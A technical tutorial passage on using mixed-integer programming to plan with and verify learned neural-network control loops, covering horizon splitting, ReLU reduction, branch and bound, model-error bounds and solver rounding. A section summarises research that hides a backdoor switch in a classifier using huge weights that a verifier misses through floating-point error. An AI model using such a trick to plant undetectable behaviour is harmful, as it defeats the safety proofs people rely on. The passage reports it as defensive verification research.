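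The algorithm finds the potentials by alternating between two problems. The first minimizes the sum of the potentials, plus a small penalty on their squares, while satisfying the inequality for every pattern collected so far. The second is a one-step MILP that finds the pattern that violates the inequality most. The algorithm adds this pattern to the list and repeats until no violation remains. This could take as many rounds as there are patterns, but the whole search took at most 10 seconds for the reservoirs and buildings, and between 345 and 1,700 seconds for the vehicles.

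Potentials that depend only on whether a neuron is active brought no significant improvement in preliminary tests. Say and colleagues therefore divided each neuron's output range into two or three intervals, each with its own potential and an extra binary. The times below include computing the potentials:

| Task | No potentials | Two intervals | Three intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 reservoirs | 33 s, 1 node | 100 s, 714 nodes | 90 s, 674 nodes |
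| 4 reservoirs | 301 s, 1,236 nodes | 110 s, 1,924 nodes | 232 s, 1,294 nodes |
| 3 rooms | 260 s, 289,529 nodes | 88 s, 2,501 nodes | 194 s, 10,891 nodes |

With two intervals, the three-room program has three times as many binaries (9,600 instead of 3,200), but the solver finished in a third of the time. It visited 99% fewer nodes, though time fell by less because each node took longer. With four reservoirs, the solver finished sooner despite visiting more nodes. With three reservoirs, the potentials only slowed the solver down, since the original program needed no branching.

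The solver still found no plan for the harder tasks, including both vehicle maps. On the smaller map, two intervals lowered the upper limit on total reward from −261.4 to −267.2 with about half as many nodes, but on the larger map the limit barely moved. The potentials limit a plan's reward, which does little to help the solver find a feasible plan. Say and colleagues suggest that the potentials could also help with verification, since a safety check can be written as a maximization, but they didn't test this.

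## Splitting the horizon, shrinking the networks and changing the solver

Solve time often multiplies with every added step, so ten one-step programs usually take far less time than one ten-step program. Engineers can also reduce solve time by training networks with fewer ReLUs or by replacing the general MILP solver with a search built for neural networks.

### Restarting from a box

For n state variables and T steps, computing a box after every step and restarting from it takes 2nT small programs, each with a single copy of the loop. With four state variables, ten steps and 20 uncertain neurons per step, the worst case is 80 searches of about a million combinations each, instead of one search of 2^200 combinations.

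*OVERT* builds the box from the solver's proven bounds rather than the best solutions found, so that the box contains every reachable state even if the solver stops early.

The drawback is that each box includes states the plant cannot reach. Suppose a plant with two state variables rotates its state by 45 degrees around the origin at every step. The square with both variables between −1 and 1 becomes a diamond, and the smallest box around the diamond is √2 times as wide as the square. If we restart from the box at every step, the box after eight steps is 16 times as wide as the original square, although the true set is that square again. This growth is known as the wrapping effect.

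Unrolling two steps at a time removes the error in this example, because a quarter turn maps the square onto itself. Adding four sides to the polytope, facing along the diagonals, also removes it, because the polytope can then describe both the square and the diamond exactly, but this requires eight optimizations per step instead of four. With a single state variable, as in the running example, restarting adds no error.

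The error grows with the number of steps rather than the length of time they cover. In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) point out that controllers that act more often usually perform better but need more steps to cover the same period, so existing methods can prove them safe for fewer states. Their method avoids fixed steps by replacing the controller with local linear models plus a bounded error.

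### Mixing long and short blocks

*OVERT* combines one-step programs with longer ones. In one test, a controller with two layers of 50 neurons has to keep a pendulum's angle above −0.2167 radians for 25 steps. Restarting after every step took under four minutes, but the boxes were too loose to prove the property. The mixed version unrolled steps 0 to 10, 10 to 20 and 20 to 25, restarting only between these blocks, and proved the property in just under 12 minutes.

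The mixed version still computes one-step boxes inside each block, because bounding the plant's equations requires a range for every state. With a learned plant, the same boxes could supply the big-M constants.

Checking a single property directly can save more time than splitting the horizon. Another test in the paper uses a cart on a spring, steadied by a rotating weight, and a controller with three layers of 100 neurons. Computing boxes for 15 steps, with a restart every five, took over 18 hours. Checking only whether the cart can leave its safe range took under nine minutes, even though the programs for this check unrolled the loop from the start without restarts. The paper recommends the direct check unless the boxes themselves are needed. Boxes can answer several questions, though. In a test with a car, they showed that the car never reaches its goal within ten steps.

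The best block lengths depend on the problem, and *OVERT* sets them by hand. Sidrane and Tumova (2024), in *TTT*, choose them automatically from a time budget. Their algorithm first unrolls one step from the start, then two, then three, always beginning at step 0. These early boxes are tight, which matters because an early error affects every later step. The algorithm continues as long as

(number of steps in the horizon) × (longest time per step so far) < remaining budget.

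It then covers the rest of the horizon in blocks of roughly equal length. For example, if the first phase ends at step 4 of 10, two blocks of three steps follow.

The rule assumes that solve time is proportional to block length, although it can grow exponentially. The algorithm corrects its estimate after each program and stops programs that run too long, but it can still exceed the budget. A larger budget usually gives tighter boxes.

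Sidrane and Tumova tested the method on the car over ten steps, using controllers with one hidden layer. The error below is the total volume of the boxes divided by the total volume of the smallest boxes around a million simulated trajectories:

| Neurons | One step at a time | Blocks chosen by hand | Blocks chosen automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.3 s, error 37.7 | 400 s, error 4.90 | 117 s, error 3.89 |
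| 200 | 11.1 s, error 37.9 | 378 s, error 5.29 | 131 s, error 4.43 |

The differences in volume look large because doubling the width of a four-dimensional box multiplies its volume by 16. Measured by width, the errors in the first row are 1.88, 1.31 and 1.28. The automatic method was 21% faster than the hand-chosen blocks on the pendulum and 24% faster on the cart, with similar or smaller errors. All these plants have known equations, so the times may differ for learned dynamics.

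### Splitting the starting set

We can also divide the starting set into pieces and solve a separate program for each. A smaller piece leaves fewer neurons uncertain, and a computer can process the pieces in parallel.

In the running example, interval bounds left all four neurons uncertain. If we split the starting set at x_0 = 0, the controller's neuron is inactive in the lower piece, so z_0 = x_0 + 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5 and only the first dynamics neuron needs a binary. In the upper piece, the controller's neuron is active, so x_0 cancels, z_0 is always 0.5, and the program needs no binaries.

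Splitting at 0 has the same effect as branching on s_0. A split at x_0 = 1 would be less useful, because the controller's neuron could still be active or inactive in the lower piece. Dividing each of four state variables into ten parts already gives 10,000 pieces. In preliminary trials, *OVERT* obtained tighter reachable sets by splitting the starting set, but it leaves the effect on running time to future work.

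### Removing ReLUs during training

An engineer who trains the dynamics network can choose one that is easier to optimize over. Liu and colleagues start with a large network and replace most of its ReLUs with either the identity, which outputs z, or zero, so those neurons need no binary variables. Each replaced neuron acts like a stable one, except that it does so for every input and the replacement changes the function that the network computes.

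During training, each neuron has a probability for each of the three options, and its output is a randomly weighted mix of them. The training objective is the prediction error plus a penalty on the total probability of the ReLU option, and gradient descent adjusts the network's weights and the probabilities together. The method then fixes the neurons with the highest probability of being the identity or zero, trains the rest further, and repeats with a lower limit on the number of ReLUs. This produces a series of smaller and smaller models.

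In a test with a known answer, the data came from functions of two variables with four linear pieces. The method reduced a network from 576 ReLUs to two and recovered the functions almost exactly. Two ReLUs are enough because two lines can divide a plane into four regions.

The robot tasks were pushing a T-shaped object, shaping a rope and sorting objects into piles. The full pushing model had 768 ReLUs, and the researchers tested reduced versions with 36, 24, 18 and 15. With 15 ReLUs, a ten-step plan needs at most 150 binary variables instead of 7,680. The sorting model began with 512 ReLUs and was trained on two objects, but the planner could use it to sort up to eight objects.

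Prediction error rose only slightly as the number of ReLUs fell. Control was best at an intermediate size, where the model was still reasonably accurate and the solver could optimize over it well. The MILP planner beat MPPI, which samples many plans and averages them, giving the better ones more weight. It also beat the reinforcement learning algorithms PPO and SAC when they had the same number of interactions with the environment.

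Keeping the identity as an option preserves linear behavior that adds almost no work for the solver. Ordinary pruning discards this behavior because it only removes neurons. Liu and colleagues found that pruned models with the same number of ReLUs had larger prediction errors in every task and gave worse control in the pushing task.

MPC can tolerate a slightly worse model because it measures the state again after every step. In verification, however, a proof for the reduced network does not apply to the original, so if an engineer reduces the controller, the reduced version is the one to deploy.

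### Stable and binarized neurons

Training can also encourage neurons to keep one sign, without removing any neurons. An uncertain neuron's input has a negative lower bound l and a positive upper bound u, so training can compute these bounds and penalize negative values of l·u. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* applies this idea to image classifiers. In a closed loop, the bounds should cover the states at every step of the horizon, since a neuron that is stable over the starting set may become uncertain later.

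A penalty on the absolute values of the weights is simpler. It drives many weights to zero, which simplifies the constraints. *OVERT* retrained a controller with three layers of 25 neurons using this penalty and reports a significant speedup in computing reachable sets. This was a single experiment, and the paper notes that the effect on control performance still needs study.

Binarized networks change the neurons more drastically. Every weight and every neuron's output is either −1 or 1, and a neuron outputs 1 if the sum S of its weighted inputs is at least zero. For a neuron with k inputs and no bias, a binary s encodes this exactly:

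S ≥ −k(1 − s)

S ≤ −1 + (k + 1)s

The output is 2s − 1. The constants can be fixed in advance for any starting set and horizon, because S always lies between −k and k. Since S is a whole number, S < 0 means S ≤ −1, so the encoding needs no small margin ε. If the states and inputs are also binary, the whole program contains only binary variables.

Say and Sanner proposed planning with binarized neural networks in 2018, for tasks with discrete states and actions. These networks are less well suited to continuous quantities such as an angle or a water level, which they must represent with several bits. A binarized neuron also can't pass on a continuous value as an active ReLU can, so a network may need more neurons, each with its own binary variable.

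### Local search between solver calls

The remaining approach keeps the networks and changes how we search. Sherlock, the tool of Dutta and colleagues, still uses a MILP solver but does much of the work with a faster local search. To find the largest value that an output can take, it repeats two steps:

1. Starting from an allowed input, climb until the output stops improving, at a value v.
2. Ask the MILP solver for any input with an output of at least v + δ, where δ is a chosen tolerance. If there is one, climb again from there. If there is none, stop and return v + δ.

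The search can take large steps because the network is linear wherever the activation pattern stays the same, which lets one linear program find the best input in the whole region. A small random step then moves the search into a neighboring region.

The result is a valid upper bound that exceeds the true maximum by at most δ. The method always finishes, because each round raises the value by at least δ. If the first input's value is 2 below the maximum and δ is 0.05, there are at most 40 rounds. The last solver call must still prove that nothing better exists, but a high value of v lets it discard more branches.

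Dutta and colleagues compared Sherlock with a plain MILP on 16 networks, 12 of them from unrolled loops. On a single processor core, the plain MILP was faster on the smaller networks, where both methods were quick, and Sherlock was faster on the six largest. On a network with 3,057 neurons in 19 layers, Sherlock took 67 minutes and the plain MILP took 15 hours. On the largest, with 6,845 neurons in 127 layers, Sherlock finished in under four minutes while the plain MILP timed out. Sherlock's first climb on that network happened to reach the maximum, and the linear relaxation proved it was the maximum without branching. Sherlock took almost six hours on a smaller network with 3,822 neurons.

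### Branch and bound on a graphics processor

Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN run branch and bound on a graphics processor and compute bounds by linear bound propagation instead of solving linear programs. Each branch fixes some neurons as active or inactive, and the bounds have to use these constraints. If a neuron is fixed as active, its input z to the ReLU satisfies z ≥ 0. Then f + βz is at least as large as f for any quantity f and any β ≥ 0, so an upper bound on f + βz is also an upper bound on f. The verifier adjusts β by gradient descent to lower this bound.

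In the running example, x_0 lies between −1 and 2, so −x_0 can be as high as 1. In the branch where the controller's neuron is active, its pre-activation x_0 can't be negative. Setting β = 1 gives −x_0 + x_0 = 0, which is the exact bound for this branch.

BaB-ND, a planner by Shen and colleagues, adapts this kind of search to learned models but splits the ranges of the control inputs instead of the neuron states. Two inputs over 20 steps give 40 ranges, regardless of the network's size. For each region of plans, BaB-ND samples to find a good plan and estimates a lower bound on the cost, which it uses to discard regions.

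The earlier planning example starts at −1 and aims for 1 over two steps. If u_0 is 0 or less, the first neuron is inactive and every plan has an objective value of at least 2. The plan u_0 = u_1 = 0.9 has an objective value of 1.3, so the planner can discard the lower half of the range for u_0.

The planner prioritizes regions that contain good plans, but also picks others at random, favoring those with low cost bounds. It prefers to split an input whose range is wide and whose best samples lie mostly on one side. It estimates the cost bounds from sampled neuron ranges, so it may discard the region with the best plan and does not prove that its answer is optimal.

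Shen and colleagues compared BaB-ND with the MILP method of Liu and colleagues on 36 combinations of model size and horizon. They simplified the pushing task by removing the obstacles and counting only the final cost. With a 300-second limit, the MILP solver found the optimal plan in six cases, a suboptimal plan in three and no plan in the other 27. The largest problems it solved optimally were a model with 2,440 parameters (weights and biases) over one step, one with 712 over three steps and one with 232 over five. BaB-ND handled models with more than 500,000 parameters and a horizon of 20 steps.

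In the six cases that the MILP solver solved, BaB-ND found plans with the same objective value to four decimal places, as did MPPI and the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly samples new plans near the best ones so far. Exact optimization therefore found no better plans on these small problems, but it did prove that the plans were optimal.

BaB-ND's advantage over sampling appears on harder problems. With the obstacles restored, and using a 530,000-parameter model over 20 steps, BaB-ND produced plans with an average cost of 34.7, compared with 38.9 for the cross-entropy method, 45.6 for MPPI and 60.3 for gradient descent. With 134,000 parameters and 15 steps, the cross-entropy method averaged 47.0, close to BaB-ND's 46.0. On small problems BaB-ND was slower than sampling because branching and bounding took extra computation.

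### Where a MILP solver still wins

BaB-ND treats obstacles and other restrictions as penalties in the objective, so the optimal plan may still violate one. In a MILP, a limit on total energy use is one linear constraint, and so is a rule that at most two of five pumps may run at once. The solver either satisfies all such constraints or proves that no plan can. If it stops early, it also reports an optimality gap.

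BaB-ND's estimates can't support a safety proof, but α,β-CROWN computes valid bounds and can replace a MILP solver for many safety checks. A MILP is most worth using when the network has few uncertain neurons and the problem involves many linear or logical conditions.

A MILP can also beat other specialized tools. *OVERT* compared its MILP method with dReal, a solver that handles nonlinear equations directly, and NNV, which tracks sets of reachable states as polytopes. The tests used the pendulum over 25 steps and the cart over 15, with smaller controllers than before and a limit of 12 hours:

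| Task | Safety question: dReal | Safety question: MILP | Reachable sets: NNV | Reachable sets: MILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | time limit | 77 s | 483 s, no proof | 99 s |
| Cart | 12,655 s | 79 s | time limit | 232 s |

By step 8 of the cart problem, NNV was tracking nearly two million polytopes, because each uncertain ReLU can split a set in two. The comparison somewhat favors the MILP, since NNV was designed for continuous-time plants and the researchers had to add support for discrete steps.

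## What a solver's answer proves about the real system

The MILP encodes the two networks exactly, so a completed proof covers every trajectory of the modeled loop. The real system can still behave differently because the plant doesn't match the dynamics network exactly, and both the solver and the deployed controller round numbers.

### How model error adds up

Let f be the real plant. The real state follows y_{t+1} = f(y_t, π(y_t)), and the model follows x_{t+1} = F(x_t) = g(x_t, π(x_t)) from the same start. Suppose the dynamics network errs by at most ε per step, so that

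|f(x, u) − g(x, u)| ≤ ε

for every state and input that can occur. Suppose also that the learned closed loop has Lipschitz constant L, meaning that F(x) and F(y) are at most L times as far apart as x and y. If e_t is the distance between the real and the modeled state at step t, then

e_{t+1} ≤ |f(y_t, π(y_t)) − F(y_t)| + |F(y_t) − F(x_t)| ≤ ε + L·e_t.

Each step adds a new error of up to ε and multiplies the old one by up to L. Since e_0 = 0, this gives e_1 ≤ ε, e_2 ≤ ε(1 + L) and in general

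e_T ≤ ε(1 + L + … + L^{T−1}).

For ε = 0.01, the bound is:

| L | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1.5 | 0.13 | 1.13 | 66.5 |

The bound never exceeds ε/(1 − L) over any horizon if L is below 1, but it grows exponentially if L is above 1 and soon becomes too large to be useful. A safety proof for the model also holds for the plant if the modeled state stays farther from the unsafe set than this bound at every step.

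The bound is crude because L is a worst case over the state space, and engineers often have only an overestimate of it. In the running example, the true L is 1. Computing the slopes of the two networks separately and then combining them gives 1 + 1·1 = 2, which ignores that the controller cancels part of the state. With ε = 0.1, the ten-step bound is 1 for L = 1 and 102.3 for L = 2.

### Error variables

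A tighter method puts the error into the program, in the same way as a disturbance:

x_{t+1} = g(x_t, u_t) + w_t, with |w_t| ≤ ε.

If this program is infeasible, the property holds for the real plant. For any real trajectory, the values w_t = f(y_t, u_t) − g(y_t, u_t) stay within the limit, so the trajectory satisfies all the constraints of the loop. If it also violated the property, it would be a solution to the program. The argument doesn't require a Lipschitz constant, and each state variable can have its own ε.

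In the running example with ε = 0.1, the state stays in [−0.6, 0.1] after the start, as it did with disturbances of that size, so the proof that x ≥ 1 is unreachable now covers the real plant too. After ten steps, the range is only 0.1 wider at each end than the model's. But the program is harder to solve. At step 1, the controller's pre-activation now lies in [−0.6, 0.1] and the dynamics neuron's in [−0.1, 0.5]. Both ranges cross zero, so the two neurons that tight bounds had made stable are uncertain again, and the program needs all four binaries.

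A solution of this program doesn't show that the plant is unsafe. The solver chooses each w_t freely, but the actual error depends on the state and the input, so the solution may be a trajectory that the plant can't follow.

The bound ε must hold everywhere the real trajectory goes. If an engineer knows it only for some region of states and inputs, the proof must also show that no trajectory leaves that region. The step-by-step check for state boxes proves this if it includes the error variables.

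A planner can't use error variables this way. The solver would pick the errors that give the plan the best objective value, so plans would exploit model error even more. A planner has to satisfy its state limits for every possible error, for instance by tightening them by a bound on the accumulated error.

### Finding a valid ε

Akintunde and colleagues let the user choose how to measure the error of the dynamics network and suggest the average over a representative sample. This average is not a valid ε because it doesn't bound the error at every state. A model that is off by 1 for one state in a thousand and exact elsewhere has an average error of 0.001, but the solver's solution may use that one state. The largest error in a test set isn't valid either because, as with bounds taken from data, the true maximum may lie between the samples. Akintunde and colleagues also point out that a large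 enough network can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, but this doesn't bound the error of the trained network.

When the physics is known, the error can be computed. In their pendulum model, with angle θ, angular velocity v and torque u, one time step is

next v = v + 0.75·sin θ + 0.15u

next θ = θ + 0.05·(next v).

If a ReLU network replaces only sin θ and is off by at most δ, the model's error is at most 0.75δ in the velocity and 0.0375δ in the angle. The network has a single input, so its graph is a straight line between neighboring kinks. Its largest distance from the sine occurs at a kink, at an end of the range, or where the sine has the same slope as the line. Checking these finitely many points gives δ, apart from rounding. The resulting ε is valid for the pendulum equations, but a real pendulum needs an extra allowance for effects the equations leave out,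 such as friction.

If the function a network approximates can also be encoded as a MILP, a solver can find the network's largest error. Schwan and colleagues maximize the difference between a network controller and the model predictive controller it imitates, then check that a robust version of the model predictive controller tolerates a disturbance of that size. The same calculation would work for a dynamics network and a piecewise-linear plant.

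Without equations, a Lipschitz argument can extend measured errors to the states in between. Suppose every allowed pair of state and input is within r of a measured one, the measured errors are at most e, and the plant and the network have Lipschitz constants L_f and L_g. Then

ε = e + (L_f + L_g)·r

is valid everywhere. With e = 0.01, both constants equal to 2 and r = 0.01, ε is 0.05. But this takes a lot of data. If each variable covers a range of length 2, the pendulum's angle, velocity and torque need 100 values each, or a million samples, and a system with six variables needs 10^12. The constant L_f also has to come from knowledge of the plant, since data can show that it is at least some value but not that it is at most that value.

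Random testing needs fewer samples but gives only a statistical guarantee. We could run the real loop 3,000 times from random starts and record the largest one-step error on any run. If more than 0.1% of all runs had a larger error, the chance of seeing none of them would be below 0.999^3000, or about 5%. A proof that uses the recorded error as ε therefore covers, with 95% confidence, at least 99.9% of runs from the same distribution of starts. The runs must not be part of the training data. For a single safety property, the MILP adds little, because 3,000 runs without a violation would support the same claim directly. But the same ε can be reused for other unsafe sets and targets, as long as the controller and the distribution of starts stay the same.

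### Replaying counterexamples

A counterexample is a trajectory of the model, so an engineer has to replay it before treating it as a fault in the real system. The engineer starts the deployed controller at x_0 and lets a simulator or the plant produce the later states. A simulator is safer, since a replay that reproduces the counterexample ends in an unsafe state.

The pendulum traces that Akintunde and colleagues print allow a partial check. In the one-step trace, the modeled velocity reaches the limit of −0.200. Putting the same state and torque into the original equations gives −0.204, so the violation is real. In another trace, with two steps, the model predicts velocities of −0.075 and −0.176, while the equations with the same torques give −0.079 and −0.185. The gap grows from about 0.004 to 0.009 because both steps err in the same direction. The final angle is 0.036 instead of 0.037,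 still above the limit of π/100 (about 0.031), so this counterexample also holds. (A full replay would recompute the second torque, since the controller would see a slightly different state.)

If the replay reproduces the violation, the trajectory shows where the controller needs more training, as Akintunde and colleagues suggest. If it doesn't, the model is inaccurate somewhere along the trajectory, and the engineer can add the measured steps to the training data. A failed replay doesn't prove the loop safe, because a nearby starting state may still lead to a violation.

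It makes sense to solve the program without error variables first, because its counterexamples are more likely to be real, and then to add the error variables when looking for a proof.

### Near-integers and large constants

Solvers compute with floating-point numbers, which hold about 16 significant digits, and accept small violations of the constraints. According to Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling*, the default tolerance is 10^−5 for integer variables and 10^−6 for constraints. A binary variable with the value 0.00001 therefore counts as 0. If the constraint on a neuron's output a is a ≤ u·s, where s is the neuron's binary variable and the upper bound u is 10^6, a neuron that should be off can then output 10.

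If both constants of the dynamics neuron in the running example had this size, the solver could accept x_1 = 9.5 and report that x ≥ 1 is reachable, although the true maximum is 0. With the original u = 2.5, the neuron can output at most 0.000025 when it should output 0.

Leaks of this kind only add solutions, so on their own they can cause false alarms but not false proofs. Running the controller and dynamics networks from the reported initial state reveals these false alarms. In planning, leaks can produce a plan whose predicted states the dynamics network would not output.

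The best remedy is a small big-M constant. Gurobi's *IntFeasTol* can also be set as low as 10^−9, which would cut the leak from 10 to 0.001, but very tight values may significantly increase the running time. Gurobi's *IntegralityFocus* is a separate setting for such leaks, which its documentation calls "trickle flow". Indicator constraints, which state the if-then rule directly, may also be more accurate, though they are often slower.

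Rounding can also make a solvable program look infeasible, which is more dangerous because a safety check treats infeasibility as proof of safety. Gurobi's documentation demonstrates this by rescaling the variables of a linear program by random factors, which wouldn't change the optimal value in exact arithmetic. With factors of up to 10^7, the solver still found the right optimum, though with warnings. With factors of up to 10^8, it stopped almost at once and reported the program as "infeasible or unbounded". The documentation recommends keeping the coefficients within six orders of magnitude of each other.

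Akintunde and colleagues acknowledge that rounding could in theory invalidate their results, but say they encountered no problems from it. Other researchers have deliberately looked for such problems.

### Fooling a complete verifier

A complete verifier, such as Tjeng and colleagues' MILP tool MIPVerify, either proves a property or finds a counterexample, at least in exact arithmetic. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues built networks that MIPVerify misjudges (*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, 2021).

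Their trick is a neuron that adds ω, −ω and 1, where ω is a huge number such as 10^17. The sum should be 1, but floating-point numbers of that size are 16 apart, so ω + 1 rounds to ω, and the sum is 0 unless the 1 is added last. The deployed network adds the 1 last, but a MILP solver may add the terms in a different order. Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK each missed the existing counterexample in all 8,500 parameter settings the researchers tried.

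They then used this neuron as a hidden switch in a digit classifier. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the network adds 1 to the digit it recognizes. MIPVerify reported that an attacker could cause errors on 4.38% of the test images, the same as for the original network. The correct figure was 100%, since the allowed range included changing that pixel. The huge weight is easy to spot, but the trick also worked when the weight was spread over 20 or 50 layers.

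Tight big-M constants don't prevent this problem, because the large numbers are in the weights and MIPVerify already tightens its bounds. Zombori and colleagues suggest randomly changing every weight by up to one part in a billion. This didn't affect the classifier's accuracy. In a modified network whose switch still worked, MIPVerify then detected the problem on 98.3% of the images. They expect other attacks to get past this defense.

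MIPVerify can be wrong about a trained network even when nobody has manipulated its weights. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, dimmed an image until MIPVerify could only just prove that no small change would alter its label. They then tried tiny random changes, looking for one that made the running network give a different label. With 64 images and five ways of computing the network's convolutions, they succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. CROWN, a looser method, couldn't prove robustness for any of the dimmed digit images, so its looseness protected it from these errors, but networks with specially chosen weights fooled it too.

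These cases lie very close to the limit of what is true, so for an ordinary controller, a proof with a comfortable margin is much less likely to be wrong. However, Jia and Rinard warn that an arbitrary margin guarantees nothing, because some networks greatly amplify rounding errors. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested a formally verified certifier that computes in exact arithmetic, but whose certificates apply to a network that doesn't round. For three normally trained image classifiers, a search found no false certificates at the usual limits on image changes. Murray then added a bias of a million to each neuron in one layer of the digit classifier and subtracted its effect in the next. Accuracy barely changed (98.33% instead of 98.40%), but at least 24 of the 9,549 certificates were false.

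### Rounding in the deployed controller

In a closed loop, the dynamics network never runs in the real system, so its rounding doesn't matter. The controller's does. If its computed output differs from the exact one by at most η, the program can include this as another error variable:

u_t = π(x_t) + v_t, with |v_t| ≤ η.

Murray derives bounds of this kind for a whole region of inputs and proves them correct with the proof assistant Rocq. Murray tests the method only on classifiers, but it bounds the network's outputs, which is what a controller needs. The bound depends on how the hardware adds and multiplies, so a different chip or software library may require a new bound.

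Another solution is to run the controller in integer arithmetic, where rounding follows fixed rules that the MILP can reproduce. Mistry, Saha and Biswas encode such networks bit for bit in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*.

General software verifiers could in principle check the controller's floating-point code directly, but they are far from ready. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight of them on 912 tasks. In the runs without added library models, the tool with the most correct answers got 371 tasks right and 121 wrong. The best tool with no wrong answers solved 162.

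### Exact solvers and checkable proofs

A solver can avoid its own rounding errors by computing with fractions. Jia and Rinard doubted in 2020 that this would be fast enough for neural networks. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025) describes the first release of the open-source solver SCIP with an exact mode for MILPs. This mode uses floating-point numbers where it can round them in a safe direction, and fractions where necessary. On a standard set of problems with a two-hour limit, the exact mode solved 161 and the normal mode solved 342. The exact mode was about ten times slower overall. The test problems were general MILPs, so the slowdown for an unrolled loop could be quite different.

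SCIP can also write a certificate, a record of the proof that a much simpler program can check. For an infeasible branch, the record is a list of multipliers for the constraints. In the running example, proving that x_1 ≥ 1 is unreachable means showing that q_0 ≥ 1.5 is impossible. In the branch r_0 = 1, three of the constraints are

q_0 − x_0 + p_0 ≤ 0.5

x_0 − p_0 ≤ 0

−q_0 ≤ −1.5.

Adding them gives 0 ≤ −1, which is false, so the branch has no solution. In the branch r_0 = 0, adding q_0 ≤ 0 and −q_0 ≤ −1.5 gives 0 ≤ −1.5, which is also false. These two sums are the whole proof and can be checked by hand. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that checking one such sum takes time proportional to the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the fractions. But the full certificate needs one such sum for every closed branch, and a hard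 program can have millions of them.

The checker itself must be reliable. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that the checker built into Marabou, a widely used network verifier, computes in floating point. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) reports the first formally verified checker for neural network verification. SCIP's certificates also have a formally verified checker, and writing and checking a certificate takes no longer than solving the problem.

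SCIP's certificate starts from the program left after presolving, the stage in which the solver simplifies the constraints. Separate certificates for presolving exist only for programs with all-binary variables and integer data, which excludes an unrolled loop with continuous states. To have the whole argument checked, an engineer would have to turn presolving off, which makes the search slower.

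An exact solver's proof also depends on the big-M constants being large enough. If floating-point error made one slightly too small, the program would leave out some trajectories, and the proof would not cover them. The bound computation therefore has to be exact too, or round outward.

The verified network must also have the same weights as the one the system runs. Engineers usually train a network in one program and export it to another format for verification, and *TorchLean* (2026) warns that the proof may then concern a different network from the deployed one. It addresses this by defining networks inside the proof assistant Lean, so their meaning no longer depends on the export tool.
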